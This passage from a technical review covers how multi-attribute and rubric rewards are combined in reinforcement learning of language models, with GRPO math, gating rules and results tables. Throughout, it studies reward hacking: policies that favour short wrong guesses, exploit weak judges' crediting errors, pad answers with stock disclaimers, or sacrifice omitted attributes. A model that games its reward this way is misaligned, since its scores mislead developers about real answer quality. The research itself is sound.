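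To counter the preference for length, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the other scores:

$$s'_k = s_k - \lambda_k\, s_{\text{verbosity}}$$

Each weight λ was chosen so that the corrected score did not correlate with verbosity across a reference dataset. Lamparth and colleagues found that a correction based on pooled prompts can still leave a length bias among responses to the same prompt.

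Prompt-dependent weights make sense in decision analysis, since ranges and priorities differ between questions. But for any one prompt, ArmoRM still computes a weighted sum, so its weights can't capture the interaction between correctness and detail.

### Unequal gains from equal weights

Rubric systems usually use equal weights or weights that a person or a language model assigns. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of equal weights when the judge gives a continuous score for each criterion. The score is the judge's log-probability of "Yes" minus its log-probability of "No", so it is higher when the judge is more confident that the answer meets the criterion.

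They define the reward gain Δ_k of criterion k as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus the average for answers that don't. Any score can then be written as

$$D_{ik} = a_k + \Delta_k Y_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

where Y_ik is 1 if answer i really meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, a_k is the average score of answers that fail it, and ε_ik is the remaining error. Meeting a criterion with weight w_k therefore adds w_kΔ_k to the weighted sum on average, so equal weights give the most influence to the criteria with the largest gains. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains in one dataset averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

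Let S_i be the number of criteria answer i meets, K the total number of criteria and Δ̄ the average gain. With equal weights, subtracting one answer's reward from another's gives

$$R_i - R_j = \frac{\bar\Delta (S_i - S_j)}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar\Delta)(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\varepsilon_{ik} - \varepsilon_{jk})$$

The first term favors the answer that meets more criteria. The second depends on how large the gains are for the criteria that only one answer meets, and the third is the judge's error.

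For example, suppose three criteria have gains of 36, 15 and 15, which average 22. Answer i meets the last two and answer j meets only the first. Ignoring error, the first term is 22/3 = 7.3 and the second is (−7 − 7 − 14)/3 = −9.3. The total is −2, so answer j scores higher even though it meets fewer criteria. In the actual data, Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99% of pairs correctly when the second term favored the better answer and 86% when it favored the worse one.

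The rankings got worse when Fan and colleagues subtracted a_k from each score and divided by Δ_k to give every criterion a gain of 1. They did this using the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The table shows the percentage of groups of answers in which every pair was ranked correctly.

| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Equalized gains | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3 | 70.3 | 77.2 |
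| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9 | 12.4 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9 | 79.1 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 42.1 |

Dividing a criterion's score by its gain also divides its error. If one criterion has a gain of 30 and another a gain of 4, and both have a typical error of 3, the errors after division are 0.1 and 0.75. The criterion with the smaller gain, which the judge can barely assess, then contributes most of the noise. With raw scores, its small gain limited its influence on the ranking, so the imbalance was partly useful.

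The last column shows the method Fan and colleagues propose instead. For each group of answers, they split all the scores into a low and a high cluster, take the median of each, and limit scores to the range between the two medians. This prevents any criterion from dominating because of one extreme score. Turning every score into a yes or no would also limit the extremes, but it creates so many ties that Mistral-7B ordered only 31.4% of the PointRubric groups correctly.

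In these tests, the correct ranking is by number of criteria met, which assumes that all criteria matter equally. The experiment measures how well the scores recover that ranking, but doesn't show that people would agree with it.

A further test used PointRubric's official weights, 3 for hard requirements and 1 for soft ones, and treated the ranking by official score as correct. Even so, compared with equal weights, using the official weights in the formula raised accuracy in four of ten settings, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in two. Weights learned by a small network did better in nine of the ten settings, though usually by less than 2 percentage points, and they required labeled data.

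### How much weighting changes on fixed answers

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, isolated the effect of weighting by keeping the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed. They compared a flat list of criteria, weighted by importance ratings from 1 to 5, with a method that combined the scores through a hierarchy of topics, and with versions of both that used a more elaborate weighting scheme. The four methods picked the preferred answer in 72.2% to 73.2% of pairs with one judge and 71.3% to 73.3% with another. None was consistently best, and the more complex methods beat the flat list by at most 0.3 points.

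In most pairs, the weights probably don't affect which answer scores higher. If one answer meets every criterion that the other meets and a few more, it scores higher under any positive weights. Weights can change the result only when each answer is better on some criterion, as with the clumsy right answer and the polished wrong one in the dosing example. A test set with few such pairs will show little difference between weighting schemes.

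Two versions of a reward can rank fixed answers almost equally well and still lead to large differences after training. Fan and colleagues found that clipping the scores raised the share of correctly ranked pairs by less than one percentage point for either judge on either dataset. They then trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on each version of the reward, using three random seeds. On WritingBench, a separate test of writing quality scored by another model, the untrained policy scored 43.3, compared with 45.8 after training on the raw scores and 52.2 after training on the clipped scores.

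## What training does to a combined reward

A combination rule that ranks existing answers fairly well can still fail in training, because the policy learns which attributes are easiest to satisfy and writes more answers that satisfy them. This can happen even when every attribute is worth rewarding and the judge scores each one correctly.

### Different answers with the same total

Suppose a reward for math answers adds equally weighted scores for accuracy, format and length. A correct answer that ignores the required format and runs too long scores [1, 0, 0]. A wrong answer that uses the right format but runs too long scores [0, 1, 0]. Both total 1, so training treats them as equally good. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this profile aliasing. A wrong answer that is short and well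 formatted scores [0, 1, 1], which totals 2, so it gets a higher reward than the correct answer.

Any reward expressed as a single number, including a holistic one, gives some different answers the same score, often correctly. This aliasing does harm when the developer would consider one of the answers worse and that answer is easier to produce.

Yuan and colleagues observed this in a GRPO run on math problems. The length score gave full credit up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined format and length score must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. The answers became much shorter, and wrong answers with full marks for format and length soon dominated.

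Recovery from this point is difficult because the accuracy reward gives GRPO a training signal only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If every prompt had the average success rate, the share of eight-answer groups with no correct answer would have risen from 9% to 47% in those five steps.

### Weights that change during training

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to recalculate the weights as training proceeds. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the priority U and weight w of attribute i are

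$$U_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big)\left(1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\right)\text{softplus}(-k_p\,\Delta_i), \qquad w_i = \frac{K\,U_i}{\sum_j U_j}$$

Here μ_i is the attribute's running average score, σ_i its standard deviation and Δ_i its latest change. K is the number of attributes, μ̄ is the mean of their averages, and k_s, k_p and λ are constants. Softplus, log(1 + e^z), turns any number into a positive one. An attribute gains weight if it scores below the others, varies widely or has stopped improving.

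At step 40, accuracy was at 0.09 and the other two scores were at 0.94. With these values, the default constants would give accuracy a weight of about 2.87 and the others about 0.06 each, assuming the averages have stopped changing and treating length as a yes-or-no score. The correct but badly formatted answer would then get a reward of 2.87, and the short wrong one 0.13.

The table shows average scores on three math tests for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model.

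| Weights on accuracy, format and length | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed at 1, 1, 1 | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed at 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Adaptive | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Training with fixed equal weights made the model much less accurate than it was before training, and adaptive weights avoided this. But the mean of the accuracy, format and length scores is higher with equal weights (75.4) than with adaptive weights (66.8). The adaptive result is better only if accuracy matters more than format and length, and equal weights don't encode that preference.

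The adaptive formula doesn't express it either. It favored accuracy because accuracy lagged behind. If the lagging attribute were trivial, or if the judge scored it almost at random, the formula would still push the policy toward that attribute.

A combined reward can rise without any attribute getting worse. In a question-answering task that rewarded correctness and citations, training with adaptive weights raised a Llama model's correctness score from 37.4 to 65.7 and its citation score from 81.0 to 85.4. Yuan and colleagues also show how such a reward can encourage a shortcut. One answer cited the document that named Rob Davies, the person the question asked about, but never gave his name.

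The damage from fixed weights varied widely. With PPO instead of GRPO, the Qwen model reached 54.3% accuracy with equal weights and 57.8% with adaptive weights. When the attributes were ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, adaptive weights raised the overall score only from 78.9 to 79.5. By McClelland's formula, weights should matter little in such cases. The main results come from single runs.

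### Why the easy attribute can win

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain the problem with a simple model. The reward has a main attribute, such as correctness, and a side attribute, such as brevity. The policy can use a shortcut that always satisfies the side attribute, an intended strategy that usually satisfies the main one, or a third option that satisfies neither. Under the first two strategies, an answer satisfies both attributes with probability η. Otherwise, the intended strategy satisfies the main attribute with probability ρ. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the probabilities are:

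| Attributes satisfied | Shortcut | Intended strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Main only | 0 | 0.81 |
| Side only | 0.90 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.09 |

The expected sum of the two scores is 1.10 for the shortcut and 1.01 for the intended strategy. The shortcut scores higher because it always earns some reward, even though it satisfies the main attribute only 10% of the time, compared with 91% for the intended strategy.

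The same holds for every symmetric rule that pays something for a single attribute. A rule is symmetric if swapping the two scores leaves the reward unchanged. If f(1,0) is the reward for one attribute and f(0,0) the reward for neither, the shortcut's lead is

$$(1 - \eta)(1 - \rho)\,\big[f(1,0) - f(0,0)\big]$$

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average updates then drive the probability of the shortcut toward 1 from any starting policy that gives every option a nonzero probability. The theorem requires that η and ρ be below 1 and that satisfying another attribute never lower the reward. The main step is to show that raising an answer's reward can't lower its standardized advantage, so the shortcut has a higher average advantage than the intended strategy throughout training.

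In their calculation, the policy starts with a 45% chance of using the intended strategy and a 5% chance of using the shortcut. The intended strategy becomes more likely at first, but the shortcut then replaces it. If true quality is defined as 0.9 times the main score plus 0.1 times the side score, true quality rises and then falls toward 0.19, compared with 0.83 for the intended strategy. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with an imperfect proxy, but here both attribute scores are perfectly accurate.

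Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. A developer who values the two attributes equally should prefer the shortcut. If the true weights are w for the main attribute and v for the side attribute, the intended strategy is better only if ρw > v. In that case, the equal sum has the wrong weights, and the obvious solution is to give the side attribute less weight.

### How standardization cancels a small weight

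Under GRPO, a smaller weight may make no difference on the hardest prompts. Suppose a group of eight answers contains two short wrong answers, and the others are long. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives these advantages:

| Group | Weights on correctness and brevity | Long correct answer | Short wrong answers | Long wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.29 | −0.77 |
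| One correct | 0.9, 0.1 | 2.62 | −0.13 | −0.47 |
| None correct | 0.5, 0.5 | – | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| None correct | 0.9, 0.1 | – | 1.73 | −0.58 |

When one answer is correct, the smaller weight works as intended. When no answer is correct, the only rewards in the group are 0 and the brevity weight, and standardization scales that gap to the same size whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.001. If each answer has a 5% chance of being correct, 66% of groups contain no correct answer. If the chance is 40%, fewer than 2% of groups contain none.

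For a version of the model in which no answer can satisfy both attributes, Li and colleagues calculated how large the side weight can be, as a fraction of the main weight, before training selects the shortcut.

| Success rate of the intended strategy | GRPO without the division | GRPO, starting mostly with the intended strategy | GRPO, starting mostly with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
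| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

For the final entry, none of the ratios tested worked, even down to 0.001. A training set usually mixes easy and hard prompts, so a weight that is safe for one prompt can fail on another.

Without the division, a small weight has only a small effect. The short wrong answers in the last row of the earlier table would have an advantage of 0.075 instead of 1.73. But in *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that dropping the division can stop a policy from learning a useful side attribute. They trained a model to call software tools, with correctness scores from −3 to 3 and format scores of 0 or 1. After standard GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the correct format, compared with none after training without the division. The division probably amplified the format score in groups where correctness was tied.

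Another option is to standardize each attribute separately before adding them. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when attributes are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with GRPO's advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. The paper's method gives all K attributes the same correlation, 1/√K.

The MO-GRPO paper tested its method on translation into easily readable Japanese. A Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO eventually stopped using Japanese characters, and one such output scored 0.99 for readability. Another model preferred the translations of the MO-GRPO-trained model to those of the untrained model 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GRPO. The readability measure was also at fault, not just the combination rule, because a sound measure of Japanese readability shouldn't give English text a near-perfect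 score.

Standardizing each score separately doesn't help when no answer is correct. The correctness scores are all equal and contribute nothing, so the short answers still get an advantage of 1.73.

### Rewarding side attributes only after success

Li and colleagues propose a gated rule, under which side attributes earn nothing unless the answer satisfies the main one:

$$r = R_{\text{main}} \cdot \frac{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k R_k}{1 + \sum_k \lambda_k}$$

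R_k is the score for side attribute k, and λ_k sets how much it counts. With one side attribute and λ = 1, an answer earns 1 for satisfying both attributes, 0.5 for the main one alone and 0 otherwise. In the two-strategy example, the expected reward is 0.10 for the shortcut and 0.505 for the intended strategy. Brevity now adds reward only when the answer is correct, which no weighted sum can represent.

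In a group with no correct answer, every reward is zero, so the policy doesn't change. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, the gated rule leads GRPO to the intended strategy for any positive λ, as long as this strategy sometimes succeeds and the chance of satisfying both attributes is below 1.

To choose the main attribute for the rule, the method trains a separate copy of the policy on each attribute for 300 steps and measures how far each copy moves from the original, using Gao and colleagues' KL divergence divided by the number of tokens. The attribute that moves the policy least becomes the main one. The idea is that shortcuts usually involve answers the original policy would almost never write, such as a bare guess. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, training for brevity gave a divergence of 3.47 per token, compared with 0.29 for correctness. The method chose correctness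 in every experiment.

The result depends on the direction of the divergence. When the divergence was measured on the original policy's answers instead, the 4-billion-parameter model appeared to move less for brevity (0.15) than for correctness (0.68), because those answers seldom include the new shortcut.

A small change during training doesn't prove that an attribute matters, however. A model that is already polite would hardly change if trained for politeness, so this test could select politeness as the main attribute. Developers who know which attribute matters most can choose it directly.

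### Sums, minimums, constraints and gates in training

Li and colleagues tested these rules on math problems with two side attributes. One rewarded answers under 200 tokens, and the other rewarded negative final answers, although only about 5% of the problems had one. The table shows the share of test problems that each policy solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Rule | 1.7B, brief | 1.7B, negative | 4B, brief | 4B, negative |
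|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.026 | 0.220 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.040 | 0.213 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two scores | 0.142 | 0.387 | 0.219 | 0.051 |
| Constraint | 0.140 | 0.035 | 0.222 | 0.040 |
| Separate standardization | 0.151 | 0.033 | 0.217 | 0.021 |
| Gate | 0.453 | 0.494 | 0.581 | 0.632 |

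When the equal sum included a reward for brevity, the policies wrote answers averaging nine tokens. One guessed 1 when asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, but the correct answer is 4. Policies trained with the gated reward kept most of the accuracy gained from training on correctness alone, and their answers were 33% shorter for the smaller model and 44% shorter for the larger one.

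Unequal weights worked in one of the four cases, which combined the larger model with the reward for negative answers. That model solved nearly as many problems as with correctness alone, and only 4% of its answers were negative. The reason is unclear, because the larger model solved fewer problems than the smaller one before training. For the smaller model, Li and colleagues tried side weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost all answers negative.

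The equal sum and the unequal weights seem to fail for different reasons. For the larger model with the brevity reward, the accuracy and brevity rates on test problems give these average rewards:

| Reward formula | Policy trained on that formula | Policy trained on correctness only |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

With equal weights, the formula was at fault because guessing earned more reward. When the weights were unequal, the policy earned less reward than it could have by aiming for correctness. This was a failure of training, and the cancellation of small weights is a likely cause. Testing unequal weights without the division would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Li and colleagues didn't do this.

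The minimum rule rewards only answers that satisfy both attributes, so the theorem doesn't cover it. It still failed with the brevity reward, because long correct answers got no reward while short guesses were occasionally right and did. Under the minimum rule, 20.5% of the larger model's answers were both short and correct, compared with 33.2% under the gate. The gate rewarded correct answers of any length, which gave the policy something to learn from before it could solve problems briefly.

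The constraint rule aimed for at least half of the answers to satisfy the side attribute. It added that attribute's score to the correctness score with a weight that started at 0.5 and fell whenever the policy exceeded the target. Once every answer satisfied the side attribute, the weight fell to zero in about 20 steps, and the reward then depended only on correctness. The policy rarely recovered, which suggests that removing a bad incentive may not undo what the policy has learned from it.

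In a second set of experiments, the policies wrote programs and the side attribute was speed. The larger model solved 59.3% of problems within four attempts when trained on correctness alone, 35.0% with the equal sum and 59.5% with the gate. The gated policy's programs also ran faster on average, at 434 milliseconds instead of 486. When the side reward went to programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did, the success rate with the equal sum fell to 10.8%. These experiments didn't test unequal weights, the minimum or the constraint.

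Failure can also come too late for a short trial to reveal it. With a 30-billion-parameter model and the reward for negative answers, the equal sum matched correctness-only training for most of the run before accuracy collapsed to 4.4%. Training with the gate ended at 71.1% accuracy.

On Llama models, the gate's advantage depended on the side attribute. With the reward for negative answers, the gate reached 77.0% accuracy on the 3-billion-parameter model and 78.5% on the 8-billion-parameter model, while no other combination rule got above 12.1%. With the brevity reward, it reached only 65.7% and 62.7%, below the 76.6% that both models reached with correctness alone, and the constraint rule also stayed above 60% on both models.

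Li and colleagues designed all the side rewards for these experiments, and correctness was always the clear main goal. Many rubrics instead have several important criteria and no obvious main one. Every rule in the comparison also combined separate scores, so the results are good evidence about which decomposed rewards are easiest to exploit but can't show whether a holistic judge would have done better.

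### Rewards with a practical purpose

Liu and colleagues' math experiments used a length limit that a developer might want. Answers earned one point for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They then awarded the length point only to correct answers. The table shows results on AIME, a difficult math competition. Their GDPO method standardizes each attribute separately, then standardizes the total across the whole training batch.

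| Training | Length point for | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Any answer within the limit | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Any answer within the limit | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate improved accuracy with both methods but let more answers exceed the limit. On three of the four other math tests, it slightly lowered accuracy under GRPO. The losses without a gate were far smaller than in Li and colleagues' runs, perhaps because 4,000 tokens leaves much more room for reasoning than 200.

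Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a similar failure in an agent that answers questions by searching. The reward was a weighted sum of correctness, support from the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score climbed to about 0.50, while the share of test answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then multiplied the combined side terms by a smooth gate:

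$$g = F_1 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F_1}}$$

F₁ measures how closely the answer's words match the reference, from 0 to 1. The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F₁ is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect match. An ungated version also worked in a later comparison, but less well. The evidence comes from one developer's small-scale runs, and Verma warns that some of the project's early tests used only about 36 questions per dataset.

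### Problems a gate doesn't solve

A gate works only if the policy sometimes succeeds at the main attribute. If it almost never does, nearly every reward is zero and the policy has little to learn from. Verma suggests first training on example answers, giving partial credit or starting with easier tasks. Side rewards can also be useful in themselves. When Verma rewarded only correctness, training collapsed around step 600, while the versions with side rewards kept going. Another drawback of gating penalties is that a completely wrong answer is no longer penalized for excessive searching.

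*CONCUR* (2026) notes that a gate affects only the answers that fail it. Suppose the main score runs from 0 to 1 and an answer needs 0.5 to pass. One answer has a main score of 0.9 and a side score of 0.2, and a second has 0.6 and 0.9. Both pass, and adding the scores gives 1.1 and 1.5, so the second answer wins despite its lower main score. Li and colleagues' formula would also favor the second answer, by 0.57 to 0.54.

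A rule meant to enforce priorities can reverse them. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific ideas using a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets. An idea that meets every item therefore gets 5 points, while one that misses two primary items but meets all the others gets 7.

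## How policies exploit missing attributes and judge errors

Weights, gates and minimum scores use only the attribute scores they receive. They can't correct for a rubric that omits something users care about, like the liver warning in the dosing example, or for a judge that credits something the answer doesn't contain.

### What happens to attributes the reward omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete reward does harm. In their model, a person cares about several attributes but gives an AI system a reward that depends on only some of them. More of each attribute is always better, but resources are limited, so eventually one attribute can improve only at the expense of another.

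Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the reward covers only the first two. Overall quality is the sum of the four attributes' levels, and the sum of the squares of those levels can't exceed 100. The table shows one possible path, assuming that the rewarded attributes start at 1, the omitted ones start at 7 and no level can fall below zero.

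| Stage | Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | Reward | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Quality rises at first because the rewarded attributes start low and are easy to improve. It then falls below its starting point as the system sacrifices more and more diversity and well-being for shrinking gains in revenue and engagement.

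Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization converges, every attribute the reward omits ends at its minimum. The proof covers any continuous reward function that increases with each attribute it includes, so changing the weights doesn't prevent this.

They also give conditions under which quality eventually falls below any chosen level. From the highest-reward state whose quality is still acceptable, the system can give up some of an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one, which increases the reward. Since no acceptable state has a higher reward, the new state must be unacceptable. The argument requires that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that pushing any attribute to an extreme makes the result either impossible or unacceptable.

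Language models fit these assumptions only partly. Answer length and readers' attention are limited, so making an answer more complete can make it less concise. But accuracy and clarity may improve together, especially early in training, and developers usually stop training long before the reward reaches its maximum. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting which attributes will get worse than for predicting by how much.

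### Paying only for what can be measured

Economists had studied the same problem in employment contracts, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) draws the parallel with AI rewards. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over tying teachers' pay to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication.

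Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they don't. If measurement is exact, the best rate of pay for measured results is

$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking, respectively. C₁₂ measures how much work on basic skills raises the cost to the teacher of further work on higher-order thinking, and C₂₂ measures how quickly that cost rises with work on higher-order thinking itself. Suppose both kinds of effort have a value of 1. If they don't interfere with each other, the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is zero and the best rate is 1. The best rate falls to 0.5 when the ratio is 0.5, and to zero when the ratio is 1. If teaching basic skills makes the other task easier, the ratio is negative and the rate should be above 1.

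Home renovation is an extreme case. A homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not how much care the contractor takes, and the job is worthless without any care. If the contractor can move effort freely between speed and care, any bonus for speed draws all the effort away from care. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in that case. The result assumes the contractor will do some good work without a bonus.

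A language model also has useful behaviors before reward training begins, such as keeping to the question, and rewarding other attributes can erode them. The analogy with paid workers suggests giving less weight to an easily judged attribute when it competes with one that the judge can't assess. But a policy has no wages or dislike of work, so a developer would have to measure how training on one attribute changes the others. Under GRPO, a small weight may not reduce the incentive, because standardizing the rewards can cancel the weight.

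### Training against weak and strong judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured judge errors separately from gaps in the rubric. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on about 12,500 medical prompts and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own weighted rubric. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong judge, gpt-oss-120b.

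The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On sample answers, the weak judge matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge matched it on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. They then calculated the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

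| Subject | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

With the strong judge, the share of rejected credits had no upward trend. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters didn't help with the weak judge. On medical prompts, their share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

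A rise in the share of newly credited criteria that the judge credits wrongly doesn't by itself prove exploitation. Suppose that in each interval the judge wrongly begins to credit 20 criteria by chance, while the policy learns to meet 30 others, so the share is 40%. If the policy later learns to meet only 10 per interval, the share rises to 67%, even though the policy exploits the judge's errors no more than before.

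Results on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, make it more likely that the policy was exploiting the weak judge. When trained with that judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, it was still at 0.316 at step 450. The weak judge's own score for the policy kept rising, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop training.

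The exact shares are less certain, partly because Mahmoud and colleagues ran each combination of judge and subject only once. In a separate comparison with human experts, gpt-oss-120b also agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the credits the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may have been correct.

### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to explain and classify 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited a criterion but the whole panel rejected it. The examples in the table apply their categories to the dosing question.

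| Error | Share | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The answer must state the dose and warn people with liver disease. It passes with only the dose. |
| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | The answer must explain why people with liver disease need a lower dose. It passes by recommending the lower dose without a reason. |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The answer must warn that the drug can damage the liver. It passes by mentioning that the liver breaks the drug down. |

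The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. The policy seems to have led the judge to make more of the errors it already made, rather than new kinds.

The judges' instructions already required every part of a compound criterion to be met. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones should work better than repeating the instruction, but it can't prevent the other two errors, which also occur with single-part criteria.

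### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without them.

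Without the rubrics, the panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. In both subjects, the overall decline was smaller with the strong judge than with the weak one, but it didn't disappear.

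However, the comparison without rubrics probably favored the original model, because the researchers told the panel to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Doctors might weigh the extra content differently, but no doctors compared the answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the decline to an imbalance in the rubrics. They had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, had 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the absence of errors or other faults had 8.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than to list all the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

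During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The first change added about 13.4 points to a total score out of 100, and the second subtracted 0.2. Failing every absence criterion would have lowered the score by only 4.4 points, so the total would still have risen.

Credit for safety disclaimers rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4% of the available weight. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* notes that a policy can earn this credit by appending stock disclaimers without real reasoning about safety.

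When the policy's answers to a given prompt met more presence criteria, they tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the additional errors seem to have come mainly from the larger number of claims. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't retrain the policy on a more balanced rubric to see whether its answers got shorter and more accurate.

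### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a check that needs no outside judge. They give the policy the rubric as part of its instructions and have it write ten answers to each prompt. They then measure how probable those answers are for the same policy with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)}{|y|}\right]$$

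Here x is the prompt, C the rubric, y an answer and |y| its length in tokens. The value is normally negative because the answers are more probable when the rubric is in the policy's context. A value closer to zero means that the policy has learned to produce such answers without the rubric.

In all four runs, this measure correlated with the panel's rubric score at 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judges, it peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, and then leveled off or fell. A developer could use that peak to decide when to stop training.

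The measure can't reveal a missing attribute because its standard is an answer written to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the measure kept improving to the end, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without the rubric.

### Planting a known bias in the judge

A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has exploited or when the exploitation began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted one known bias at a time in an environment they call CHERRL. One judge scores the answer by the rubric. A second judge checks for an irrelevant feature, and the reward rises by 0.5 if the feature is present. The features were specific words, blessings, self-praise and a particular format.

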